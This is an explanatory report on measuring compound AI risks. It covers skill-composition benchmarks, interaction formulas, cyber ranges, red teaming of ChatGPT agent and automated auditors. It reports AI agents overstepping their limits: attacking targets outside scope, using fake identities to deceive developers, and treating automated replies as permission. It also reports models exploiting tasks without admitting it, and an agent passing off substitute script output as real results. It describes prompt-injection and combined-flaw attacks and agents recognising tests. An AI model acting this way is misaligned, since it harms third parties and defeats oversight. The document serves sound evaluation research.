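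Researchers checked 1,520 skills against ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. The 651 skills that passed alone form 211,575 pairs, and in 22.25% of those pairs, the two skills together had a forbidden combination. But the scanner identified capabilities by searching for patterns in the text, and it often misread what a skill could do. After a person reviewed 200 of the matches with help from two language models, the researchers estimated that only 18.2% of all matches were real risks. Their best estimate is that about 4% of the pairs are risky, which would be more than 8,000 pairs that no check of single skills could find.

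Safe actions can also add up to a harmful total without any one of them unlocking another. In a test from *EAIR* (2026), which covers groups of AI agents in companies, several agents make payments of at most $20 each that together exceed a quarterly spending cap. A hypergraph that records only which capabilities are present would miss this because it doesn't track totals. The test detects the problem by adding up the payments in the ledger.

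### Measuring the interaction

Once testers can run components together, they need a comparison that separates the effect of the combination from the effects of its parts. For two components, A and B, a factorial design uses four conditions: neither component, A alone, B alone, and both. Everything else, including the tasks and the wording of requests, stays the same. The interaction effect is:

rate(both) − rate(A) − rate(B) + rate(neither)

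Suppose an agent causes harm in 1% of runs with neither component, 3% with A alone, 4% with B alone and 20% with both. A adds 2 percentage points to the starting rate and B adds 3. If these effects added up, the rate with both would be 6%. The actual rate is 20%, so the interaction effect is 14 points. The formula adds rate(neither) back because rate(A) and rate(B) each include the starting rate, so subtracting both removes it twice.

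For Jones and colleagues' programs, the formula gives 39.4 points for Llama 2 70B with Claude 3 Opus but only 6.0 for Mixtral with Claude 3 Opus. These figures use the higher of each weak model's two rates alone. Jones and colleagues did not test a condition without either model, but its rate must be zero because there would be nothing to write the program.

The comparison needs a condition with neither component, which testers are most likely to skip because it seems to have nothing to test. Wang and colleagues sent the same harmful request to six models three times each, changing only the installed skills. The models complied in 11 of 18 runs with a risky pair installed, 12 with an unrelated pair, 11 or 12 with a single skill, and 17 with no skills. Without the no-skills runs, someone could have blamed the skills for behaviour that the request produced by itself.

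The same experiment shows that a positive interaction effect does not always mean added danger. If the two single-skill conditions had 11 and 12 harmful runs, the formula gives 11 − 11 − 12 + 17 = 5 out of 18, or about 28 points. Yet harmful runs were less common with both skills than with neither. The positive result means only that adding both skills reduced compliance by less than the sum of the reductions from each skill alone. Reporting all four rates alongside the interaction effect is safer.

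The formula can also mislead when rates are high. Suppose A and B each independently cause harm in 50% of runs, with no harm otherwise. Harm will occur in 75% of runs with both, so the interaction effect is −25 points even though neither component affects the other. The problem almost disappears at low rates. For example, independent rates of 3% and 4% combine to 6.9%, close to their sum of 7%.

The interaction effect is calculated from four measured rates, so it includes the random error from all of them. With 100 runs in each condition, the 14-point effect in the earlier example would have a 95% margin of error of nearly 10 points. An experiment large enough to show that harm occurs when both components are present may be too small to measure how much of it comes from the interaction.

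Three components need eight conditions, and the calculation is easy to get wrong. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a design with three factors at three levels each, which makes 27 conditions. It starts from the result with all three factors, subtracts the baseline and each factor's separate effect, and calls the remainder the three-way interaction. This remainder also includes interactions between two factors. Suppose a harm needs A and B, and occurs in 60% of runs with both, whether or not C is present. The remainder for all three is 60 points, although C does nothing. To isolate what needs all three, testers must also account for the pairs:

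rate(ABC) − rate(AB) − rate(AC) − rate(BC) + rate(A) + rate(B) + rate(C) − rate(none)

In this example, the result is 60 − 60 = 0, as it should be.

The result also depends on what the testers count as harm. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares agents with and without harmless skills on identical requests, using five models and three sets of tests. Adding the skills made some agents act unsafely on requests they had handled safely without them. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs that the researchers examined, the agent broke a safety requirement without achieving the harmful goal. A test that recorded only whether the agent achieved the goal would have missed those 24 runs.

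### SCR-Bench

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, June 2026) compares skills alone and together using SCR-Bench, a set of tests for skill composition risk (SCR). The tests cover three ways the output of one skill can make a later action harmful. A run counts as harmful only if something changes in the test environment, so merely describing a risky action does not count.

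In capability flow, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. The 150 cases involve access permissions, reports, devices, network settings and scheduled programs. The skill that finds the target can only read, and the other can make changes. The researchers ran each case five times in each of five conditions: neither skill, the finding skill alone, the acting skill alone, and both skills with either a neutral request or an explicit one. In the neutral request, they described an ordinary task and let the agent decide whether to connect the skills. In the explicit request, they told it to use both.

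Across nine models, the average harm rate was 0% with neither skill, 0% with only the finding skill, 1.4% with only the acting skill, and 33.6% with both skills and a neutral request. The table below omits the first two conditions because their rates were all zero. Its last column shows the result of the interaction formula for the neutral condition.

| Model | Acting skill alone | Both, neutral | Both, explicit | Interaction effect (points) |
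|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | −1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 4.1% | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 3.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% | 26.9% | 24.2 |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% | 30.7% | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% | 41.9% | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% | 47.2% | 46.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% | 74.9% | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% | 92.5% | 90.0 |
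| Average | 1.4% | 33.6% | 35.9% | 32.2 |

The low rates for single skills are not very surprising, because a run counted as harmful only if the agent found a target and then changed that same target. An agent with only the finding skill could hardly score above zero. The rates with both skills are more informative because they show how readily each model connects the skills without being told to, which ranges from never to almost always. Explicit instructions raised the average by only 2.3 points. That average is of little use to a developer using DeepSeek-V4 or Claude Opus 4.5, because the models differ so much.

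Trust transfer concerns a skill that reviews other skills. The agent is asked to install a harmful skill, either with no review or after the reviewing skill has endorsed it. Five models each went through 401 installation trials. On average, they installed the harmful skill 1.1% of the time without the endorsement and 83.9% of the time with it.

Claude Opus 4.5 installed the harmful skill every time there was an endorsement and never without one. Its rate in capability flow with a neutral request was 0.0%, so a developer who had tested only capability flow might have concluded that it handled combined skills safely. A low rate for one kind of interaction is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same model.

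Trust transfer is less clearly a case of safe parts making an unsafe whole. The reviewing skill did nothing destructive, but it endorsed something harmful. Checking its verdicts on harmful skills in isolation could have revealed the problem, but would not have shown how heavily agents relied on those verdicts.

The third mechanism, authorization confusion, occurs when an agent treats advice or background information as permission. The researchers kept 118 cases about risky decisions in areas such as security, privacy, finance and personnel, and ran them on ten models. The agent saw unrelated information, an ordinary description of the task, or another skill's strong advice, which stopped short of formal approval. The average rate of risky approval was 15.7% with unrelated information, 27.0% with the task description and 34.0% with the advice.

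| Model | Installs without endorsement | Installs with endorsement | Approves with unrelated information | Approves with task description | Approves with strong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 25.2% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 96.5% | 9.5% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 2.9% | 10.2% | 17.6% |
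| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.5% | 97.8% | 10.0% | 30.1% | 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 19.4% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | – | – | 26.9% | 40.6% | 43.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | – | – | 47.3% | 81.9% | 88.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | – | – | 10.5% | 8.9% | 17.4% |
| GLM-5 | – | – | 20.1% | 40.0% | 52.9% |

These results give the weakest support for a risk from combining skills. Most of the rise, 11.3 of 18.3 points, came from the task description, before any second skill had given advice. In 52 cases that met a stricter standard, Xie and colleagues also tested a skill that reported plain findings. The approval rate was 18.4% with the findings and 35.1% with only the task description. Relevant information of any kind may make some models more willing to approve a request, and a cautious second skill may make them less willing.

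The tests of trust transfer and authorization confusion also lack the full set of four conditions. They usefully measure how much a harm rate rises when the agent receives an endorsement or more information, but they do not measure an interaction effect.

The size of an interaction can depend on both the model and how testers present the choice. *SameFact* (2026) describes a factorial experiment on whether a change in safety-related facts affects an agent's decisions. Presenting the decision as a checkpoint made all the tested models more sensitive to the facts, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. The effects of giving the agent different sets of possible actions varied between models, and so did the interactions. A developer who changes the model behind a product should therefore measure the interactions again.

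### From mock environments to real use

SCR-Bench runs entirely in mock environments, with imitation files, services, schedules and approvals, and a simulated market for skills. This lets the researchers run harmful actions safely and record exactly what changed. Xie and colleagues note that the environments leave out the variety of real skill registries, the rules that real products enforce and the disorder of daily operation.

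These omissions could raise or lower the rates. A real product might ask the user before it changes a setting, or check each action before the agent takes it. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* reports that such a check reduced violations while keeping the benefits of the skills on harmless tasks. But a real agent may have dozens of skills, a long history with its user and far more text that it could mistake for permission. Models may also be either more careful or less careful if the files look fake.

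The researchers also chose pairs of skills that could do harm together, and tasks that gave the agent a reason to use both, so the 33.6% rate applies to situations already suited to the harm. Xie and colleagues express the risk of a chain of skills as the chance that the agent starts the chain, multiplied by the chance that the chain leads to harm once started. The benchmark's tasks make the chain more likely to start than it would be in ordinary use.

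Xie and colleagues estimate the overall risk from many possible chains as 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>, where *r* is the average risk of one chain and *N* is the number of chains. For 1,000 chains with an average risk of 0.1%, the estimate is 63%. The formula treats the chains as if they failed independently, which Xie and colleagues call an approximation. If all 1,000 chains caused harm on the same rare occasions, the overall risk would still be 0.1%.

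Multiplying the registry's 4% share of risky pairs by the benchmark's 33.6% harm rate would assume that users install skills at random, that the risky pairs in the registry resemble those in SCR-Bench, and that users give agents tasks that call for both skills. Neither study tested any of these assumptions. A developer could get a more useful estimate by finding out which skills its customers install together, choosing the pairs that could cause the most serious harm, and running all four conditions on the model and harness those customers use.

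## Evaluating tasks that need several capabilities

Testers can also give an agent a complete dangerous task and see how far it gets. The agent has to choose its own steps, carry what it learns from one to the next and recover from its own mistakes, which a test of a single prepared step does not require. The result includes any effect the components have on each other, so testers don't have to estimate performance on the whole task from separate component tests. But each attempt takes longer and costs more, and a low score does not show which component was missing.

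### Choosing the harm and building the setting

A harm scenario states who is acting, what they have at the start and what counts as success. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's abilities depend on its instructions, its tools and the systems around it, so a scenario has to specify those as well. One safety goal they give as an example is that no single failure should cause loss of life. A system can meet that goal and still kill someone when two safeguards fail together. A team looking for compound risks therefore needs scenarios in which the harm depends on several components.

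The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI models can practise attacks. The agent starts with access to an imaginary company's network and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent has to explore the network, find weaknesses, obtain credentials and analyse unfamiliar software, and later steps depend on what it found in earlier ones.

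AISI adapted its earlier tests from public capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a weakness in a small system to find a hidden piece of text (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). These tests were unrealistic and too simple, and they represented a defender's monitoring poorly. AISI then used its models of how AI could cause harm to decide what its own ranges should contain.

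Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, plans its scenarios with attack trees, which are diagrams of the routes to an attacker's goal and the conditions each step requires. Its *CyScenarioBench* uses these trees to measure how a model behaves at each stage, for example whether it follows the right branch or fixes its own errors. A tree contains only the routes its designers thought of, so testers also need to recognise when a model succeeds by another route.

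Making the setting more realistic can put outsiders at risk. OpenAI explains that AISI gave agents internet access during its range tests so that they could find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. AISI disclosed that agents repeatedly acted against real people and organisations without authorisation during one of these evaluations. AISI had intentionally permitted the internet access, so the agents had not escaped. A simulated internet avoids this danger, but any flaw in the simulation gives the agent another chance to notice that it is in a test.

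### Scoring progress and completion

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI reported that the model had finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

These two scores give more information together than separately. The three successful attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so its seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly better than Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement in the average came from the three successes. Someone who saw only the averages might have assumed that the model always gets two-thirds of the way and never steals anything.

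Counting steps is most useful when no model finishes, because it can still show which one got further. However, the steps are not equally hard, so an agent that completes 16 of the 32 is not necessarily halfway to causing the harm. The 32 steps also form nine larger milestones, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses to score progress. Scoring by milestone gives less weight to a stage that happens to contain many small steps, but it makes it harder to see where an agent stopped.

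An agent can complete a task without having all the capabilities the task was meant to require. AISI found that every model it had examined for cheating tried to exploit a task or its environment instead of solving the task as intended. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Testers therefore need to check what the agent did at each step before they count the task as a success.

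Leftovers from earlier attempts can have a similar effect. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model used progress that another model had made against the same target. Real attackers could also benefit from a badly cleaned-up intrusion, so this is worth testing on purpose. In other tests, testers should restore the environment before every attempt, or the second agent will face an easier task than the first.

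### Deciding on budgets and safeguards

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually limit how many an agent can use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

A token limit that is too low can make a capability look absent. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens in its narrow cyber tests, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what recent models can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in those tests every time within the limit, and also solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the limit.

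Success on long attempts also depends on the harness. In the range tests, the harness condenses the earlier part of the trajectory so that the agent can keep working, a method called context compaction. If the summary leaves out a credential that the agent found hours earlier, the attempt may fail even though the model had every skill it needed.

Whether to leave the safeguards on depends on what the testers want to know. AISI switched off the classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' underlying capability. The results show what could happen if someone stole the model or found a way around its safeguards. A test with the safeguards on better reflects what an ordinary customer could do. If a developer runs both tests, the difference between the two success rates shows how much the safeguards reduce the harm in that scenario.

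### Did the narrow tests predict the result?

AISI also has 95 narrow tasks that test skills such as web exploitation and cryptography in small, self-contained systems. The table combines the expert-level scores from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* with each model's first results on the range.

| Model | Expert-level narrow tasks | Finished The Last Ones |
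|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |

The narrow scores put the models in roughly the right order, since the two that could finish the range did clearly better than the one that could not. But nobody could have calculated the completion rates from those scores. AISI's April report gave Mythos Preview 73% on expert-level tasks, and multiplying that rate across the range's 32 steps predicts about one success in 24,000 attempts. Many of the steps may be much easier than an expert-level task, and AISI has not published a success rate for each step tested alone, so a proper prediction from the individual steps is not possible.

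By May, the narrow tests had become too easy to distinguish the best models. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while AISI now reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Both models still often failed at the whole attack, although they almost never failed at the narrow tasks meant to test its parts. Length may explain some of this, because the longest narrow task takes an expert an estimated 12 hours and The Last Ones takes about 20.

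Models attempt the range only a few times, which limits how well it can measure differences between them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, partly because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on various cyber benchmarks. Results on the range do not settle this, because chance could easily produce 6 successes for one model and 3 for another even if they were equally capable.

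Another comparison comes from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers both single tasks and whole scenarios.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Whole scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Success on whole scenarios more than doubled, although the single-task scores had little room to rise. Small improvements could have compounded over a long task. For example, if an attack needed ten independent steps, raising the success rate of each step from 94% to 100% would raise the chance of completing the attack from 54% to 100%. The newer model might also be better at planning and at correcting its mistakes, which the single tasks barely test. The published averages are not enough to distinguish between these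 explanations.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* observes that models often do well on separate tasks but fail to put them in order or deal with errors they have caused. A model that fails to combine its skills is less dangerous than its single-task scores suggest, so this observation doesn't support the paper's conclusion that single-task tests underestimate the risk. They would underestimate it later, when a new model learns to combine the skills and its single-task scores hardly change.

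### Testing against a defended network

The Last Ones is an easier target than many real networks. It has no active defenders, lacks common defensive tools, and does not penalize agents for actions that would trigger alerts. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

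Defenders change which capabilities an attack needs. An agent that could otherwise try one approach after another until its budget ran out must also avoid detection, and a mistake at one step can ruin its chances at every later step. In Irregular's tests, avoiding detection was the only kind of single task that GPT-6 Astra still failed about half the time. A completion rate from an undefended range could therefore greatly overestimate how often an agent would succeed against a company with a good security team.

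AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The successful models tested hypotheses, combined what they had learned about different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

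Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for each success. Under the 2.5-million-token limit used in the narrow tests, a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run would have ended about 3% of the way through, and the testers might have thought the network was secure.

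Some parts of the test made success easier. A mistake in the network setup let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so their success is not evidence that they could have broken into the outer systems. AISI also turned off one set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The range had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.

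Other differences make it hard to tell whether a real company would be easier or harder to attack. Zero Energy is small and has no real users, cloud services or neglected old systems, any of which could give an attacker another way in, although cloud services may also come with better monitoring. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or avoid a capable security team. However, AISI noted that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

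### When skill meets a tendency to exceed instructions

The range tests measure what an agent can do when told to attack. A different compound risk arises if an agent has the skill to attack and also tends to exceed its instructions. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for this before the model's public release and published the results in September 2026. AISI gave the model a security-testing task in a simulation and watched whether it carried out a supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside the task's scope.

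According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs with safeguards against cyberattacks turned off, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. After AISI changed the instructions to explicitly limit the task to a list of local systems, GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions were not the whole cause.

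These rates combine tendency and skill, because an agent must both attempt an unauthorised attack and succeed at it. An agent that attempts an attack in 30% of runs and nearly always succeeds would have about the same rate as one that attempts an attack in 90% of runs and succeeds a third of the time. Better restraint would help most with the second agent, while the first might need stronger technical barriers because its attempts rarely fail. GPT-5.5's rate of zero could likewise mean that it never tried or that it always failed.

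Testers can separate an agent's skill from its willingness to disobey by counting attempts as well as completed attacks. They can also give the agent permission to carry out the same attack in the simulation, which measures its skill without requiring it to disobey. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra also carried out unauthorised attack activities, such as using fake identities to deceive developers, more often overall than the older models. It therefore probably didn't have a higher rate of completed attacks only because it finished more of the attacks it started. But skill can affect attempts too, since an agent won't attempt an attack it doesn't think of.

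A model's requests for permission can contribute to the harm they are meant to prevent. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so a test that only measured whether models ask for permission would have made GPT-6 Astra look like the safest of the three.

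OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. This is consistent with AISI's results, because a model can behave better across ordinary tasks but worse in one unusual combination of circumstances, and an average over the ordinary tasks would not reveal the worse behavior. AISI found the combination partly by using information from earlier incidents, and acknowledged that spotting kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown remains unsolved.

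AISI says the main limitation of its results is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted more or less carefully because of them. The 29.2% rate is therefore not a forecast for real use, although AISI thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described putting an agent in a closed test environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent learned the organisation's name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there. An agent that knows it is running on a safety institute's computers has good reason to suspect that it is being tested.

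### When better parts do not produce a better whole

In the cyber tests, one agent does the whole task. When a person uses a model for advice, the outcome also depends on whether she asks the right questions and can follow the answers. Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Language models had outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, including finding mistakes in procedures, but there was little evidence about whether the models helped people in a real laboratory. Earlier studies of practical laboratory work had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

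The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks in synthetic biology with language models or with only the internet. The tasks taught skills that people can use for legitimate or harmful purposes. The researchers registered their analysis plan before learning which group each participant had been in, and independent judges assessed the results.

Among the novices with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. For a typical individual task, however, the researchers estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial did not establish that the models helped with individual tasks either.

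An improvement on one task can leave the overall completion rate unchanged if another task is the bottleneck. Suppose that 50 out of 100 novices can do the first task, and only 10 can do the second, all of whom can also do the first. If a language model raises the number who can do the first task to 70 but helps nobody with the second, the average success rate per task rises from 30% to 40%, but the number of people who can complete both tasks, and so could cause harm, stays at 10.

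The trial doesn't show that this is what happened. If the two groups were about the same size, the completion rates correspond to about four people in one and five in the other. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −9 to +6 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a near doubling of the completion rate. It is evidence against a very large effect from the mid-2025 models that participants used, but later models may help novices more.

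The result is still a counterexample to the assumption that high scores on written tests imply a large increase in what novices can do. Irregular's scenarios show that success on a whole task can rise sharply when most single-task scores have little room to improve, and the biology trial shows that apparent gains on single tasks may not carry over to the whole task.

### Finding out why an attempt failed

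An agent that fails a whole task may lack one or more capabilities, or it may have failed only because of the harness or budget. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show a weakness in attacking operational technology.

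Testers can investigate a failure by starting the agent at a later stage. If Mythos Preview had received everything it needed from the office network and then completed the attack, the testers would have known that the obstacle came earlier. If it had failed again, they would have known that there was at least one more obstacle in the later part. Testers can also keep the same starting point and supply one component at a time, such as a better tool, a larger budget or a hint from an expert. In the biology trial, testers could use a later start by giving novices the finished product of a task they usually fail and seeing whether the novices can complete the rest.

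Starting halfway has the same drawback as an isolated test, because the agent lacks what it would have learned from the earlier steps. The safest approach is to use these tests to explain results on the whole task and to measure risk with full attempts.

Knowing which component is missing also helps a developer judge how long a model's failure will remain reassuring. If only one small obstacle prevents the model from causing harm, a modest update could remove it. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, only weeks after AISI had reported that the earlier version could not complete it.

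## Red teaming the complete product before release

Red teamers who notice something odd in one answer can change the next task to follow it up. A fixed test does not allow this, because every model must face the same tasks. Red teamers can also combine two weaknesses that each look harmless, so they can find compound risks that nobody thought to list. However, their results are hard to compare, because the number of problems a team finds depends on which parts of the product it searches and for how long.

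In 2025, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a compound risk in this way in ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and runs code for its users. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two flaws in the product's conventional software that seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which hostile text makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate users on websites they had logged into.

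CAISI had early access to study the product's design but red-teamed it after release, so the weakness had already reached users. OpenAI fixed it within one business day. If the testers had recorded only flaws that an attacker could exploit individually, they might have discarded both flaws before trying them together. A red team looking for compound risks should therefore keep a list of partial failures and return to it whenever someone finds another.

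### Choosing the testers and their access

The attack on ChatGPT agent required knowledge of both conventional software security and AI agents, and CAISI's team had expertise in each. A team from a single field is more likely to miss an interaction that crosses fields.

Testers also need enough time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a threat model in which a person trying to cause severe biological harm would have to question the model over weeks or months. Few teams can search for that long before a release, so developers sometimes give testers advantages that an attacker would lack. When AISI looked for ways around OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI let it read internal policies and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also stopped its enforcement system from banning AISI's accounts.

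These advantages help testers find weaknesses quickly, but the results can overstate how easily an outsider could find the same ones. By the end of the work, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked on all kinds of harmful request, and its attempts set off many moderation warnings. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding it. To test this, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its normal enforcement process and banned every red teamer active in that period. However, red teamers try to break the rules as often as they can, and a patient attacker might attract less attention.

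OpenAI also let AISI switch off some safeguards to examine others separately. But tests of the whole product were especially useful because they uncovered configuration errors that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the moderation system alone could easily have missed these errors.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a finding, because the number of problems a campaign finds depends on that definition. OpenAI recruited 16 experienced red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety and let them submit several conversations at once if they were unsafe when taken together. This matters because someone could collect harmless-looking information in separate conversations. The red teamers made 179 submissions and considered 110 of them unsafe, but only 16 exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed these or decided on review that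 its rules allowed the content.

Another group, FAR.AI, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent and found three of what OpenAI called partial vulnerabilities, which let an attacker past some of its layers of defence but not all. They deserve the same treatment as CAISI's two software flaws, since an attacker might combine them with a later discovery to get past the remaining layers.

### What joining the tools changed in ChatGPT agent

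OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It combined a research tool that writes reports from many sources, a web browser that the model operates visually, and a terminal for running code. Users could also connect it to accounts such as Google Drive.

Eight members of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared the agent with o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The two performed about equally on tasks that benefited little from searching and analysing several sources. For example, both answered the same easy virology questions and failed the same hard ones. On ten very difficult biology questions that depended on a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

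The comparison is weak evidence that search and reasoning strengthened each other, although it shows the pattern one would expect if they did. SecureBio had chosen ten questions that o3 usually got wrong, and the published results do not include the agent without its search tools.

Two SecureBio virologists then spent about ten hours red teaming the agent. They found that it was better than earlier models at "stacked" tasks, in which a user asks for background knowledge, an experimental design, protocols and practical help in a single interaction. Testing one question at a time would not measure this ability, which gave users a clearer route to potential harm.

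Joining the tools also created new ways to fail. When the agent could not install a biological design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. Seven other experts found that it answered questions at close to expert level but did worse on tasks that required it to act, possibly because of technical glitches. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its stricter safeguards, partly because several capability gains that each looked minor could together cross the threshold.

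OpenAI also warned that hostile instructions on a web page could do more damage than in its earlier products, because the agent had more tools available at once. The table shows how often the model resisted such attacks in the visual browser, compared with Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, running on o3.

| Attack | ChatGPT agent resisted | Operator with o3 resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 89% |
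| Leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Fetching private data and then leaking it | 67% | 75% |

The agent did better than Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but worse on the attack that required it to use several permissions in sequence. A single average over all three rows would have hidden this difference. The tests covered the model without the product's filters and other protections. OpenAI launched the agent with its memory switched off and its terminal limited to certain downloads, which removed some components an attacker could use.

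Another protection was to have the agent ask the user before it sent an email or made a purchase. It asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, and OpenAI considered that figure an underestimate. But the protection also depends on the user reading the request. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a test that Anthropic published in 2026, in which 1,053 paid participants each received one clearly dangerous permission request during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it, so a red team that assumes a careful user is not testing the complete product.

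OpenAI also considered whether people could combine individually harmless answers from different sessions into something dangerous. It judged the risk low because novices had gained little from the agent in an experiment. Each participant took two 60-minute quizzes, one with the agent and one without. The average score on one topic was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without, and on the other 36.9% with and 37.8% without. OpenAI had designed the experiment to detect only a large effect. An hour-long quiz is also a poor test of what someone could assemble over the weeks or months that an attacker would take under OpenAI's own threat model.

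### Automated auditors

People can read only a limited number of conversations, so developers also use AI models as red teamers. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool for this. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, such as an AI adviser at an investment firm that learns tomorrow's instructions will favour risky products. An auditor model then plays the user, invents tools and files, and talks to the model under test. If one approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model scores the conversation on qualities such as deception, and Anthropic recommends that people then read the most worrying ones.

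Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 of these descriptions. It used five models as auditors, which produced 555 conversations for each tested model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had roughly the best results overall, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that concerned Anthropic.

The auditors also found that some models tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders when they had powerful tools, unrestricted access to information and explicit instructions to act on their own. The models sometimes did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. After reading conversations with one model, the researchers identified four factors that might explain the behaviour and designed controlled experiments to vary them. Open-ended search complements factorial testing by suggesting which components to compare.

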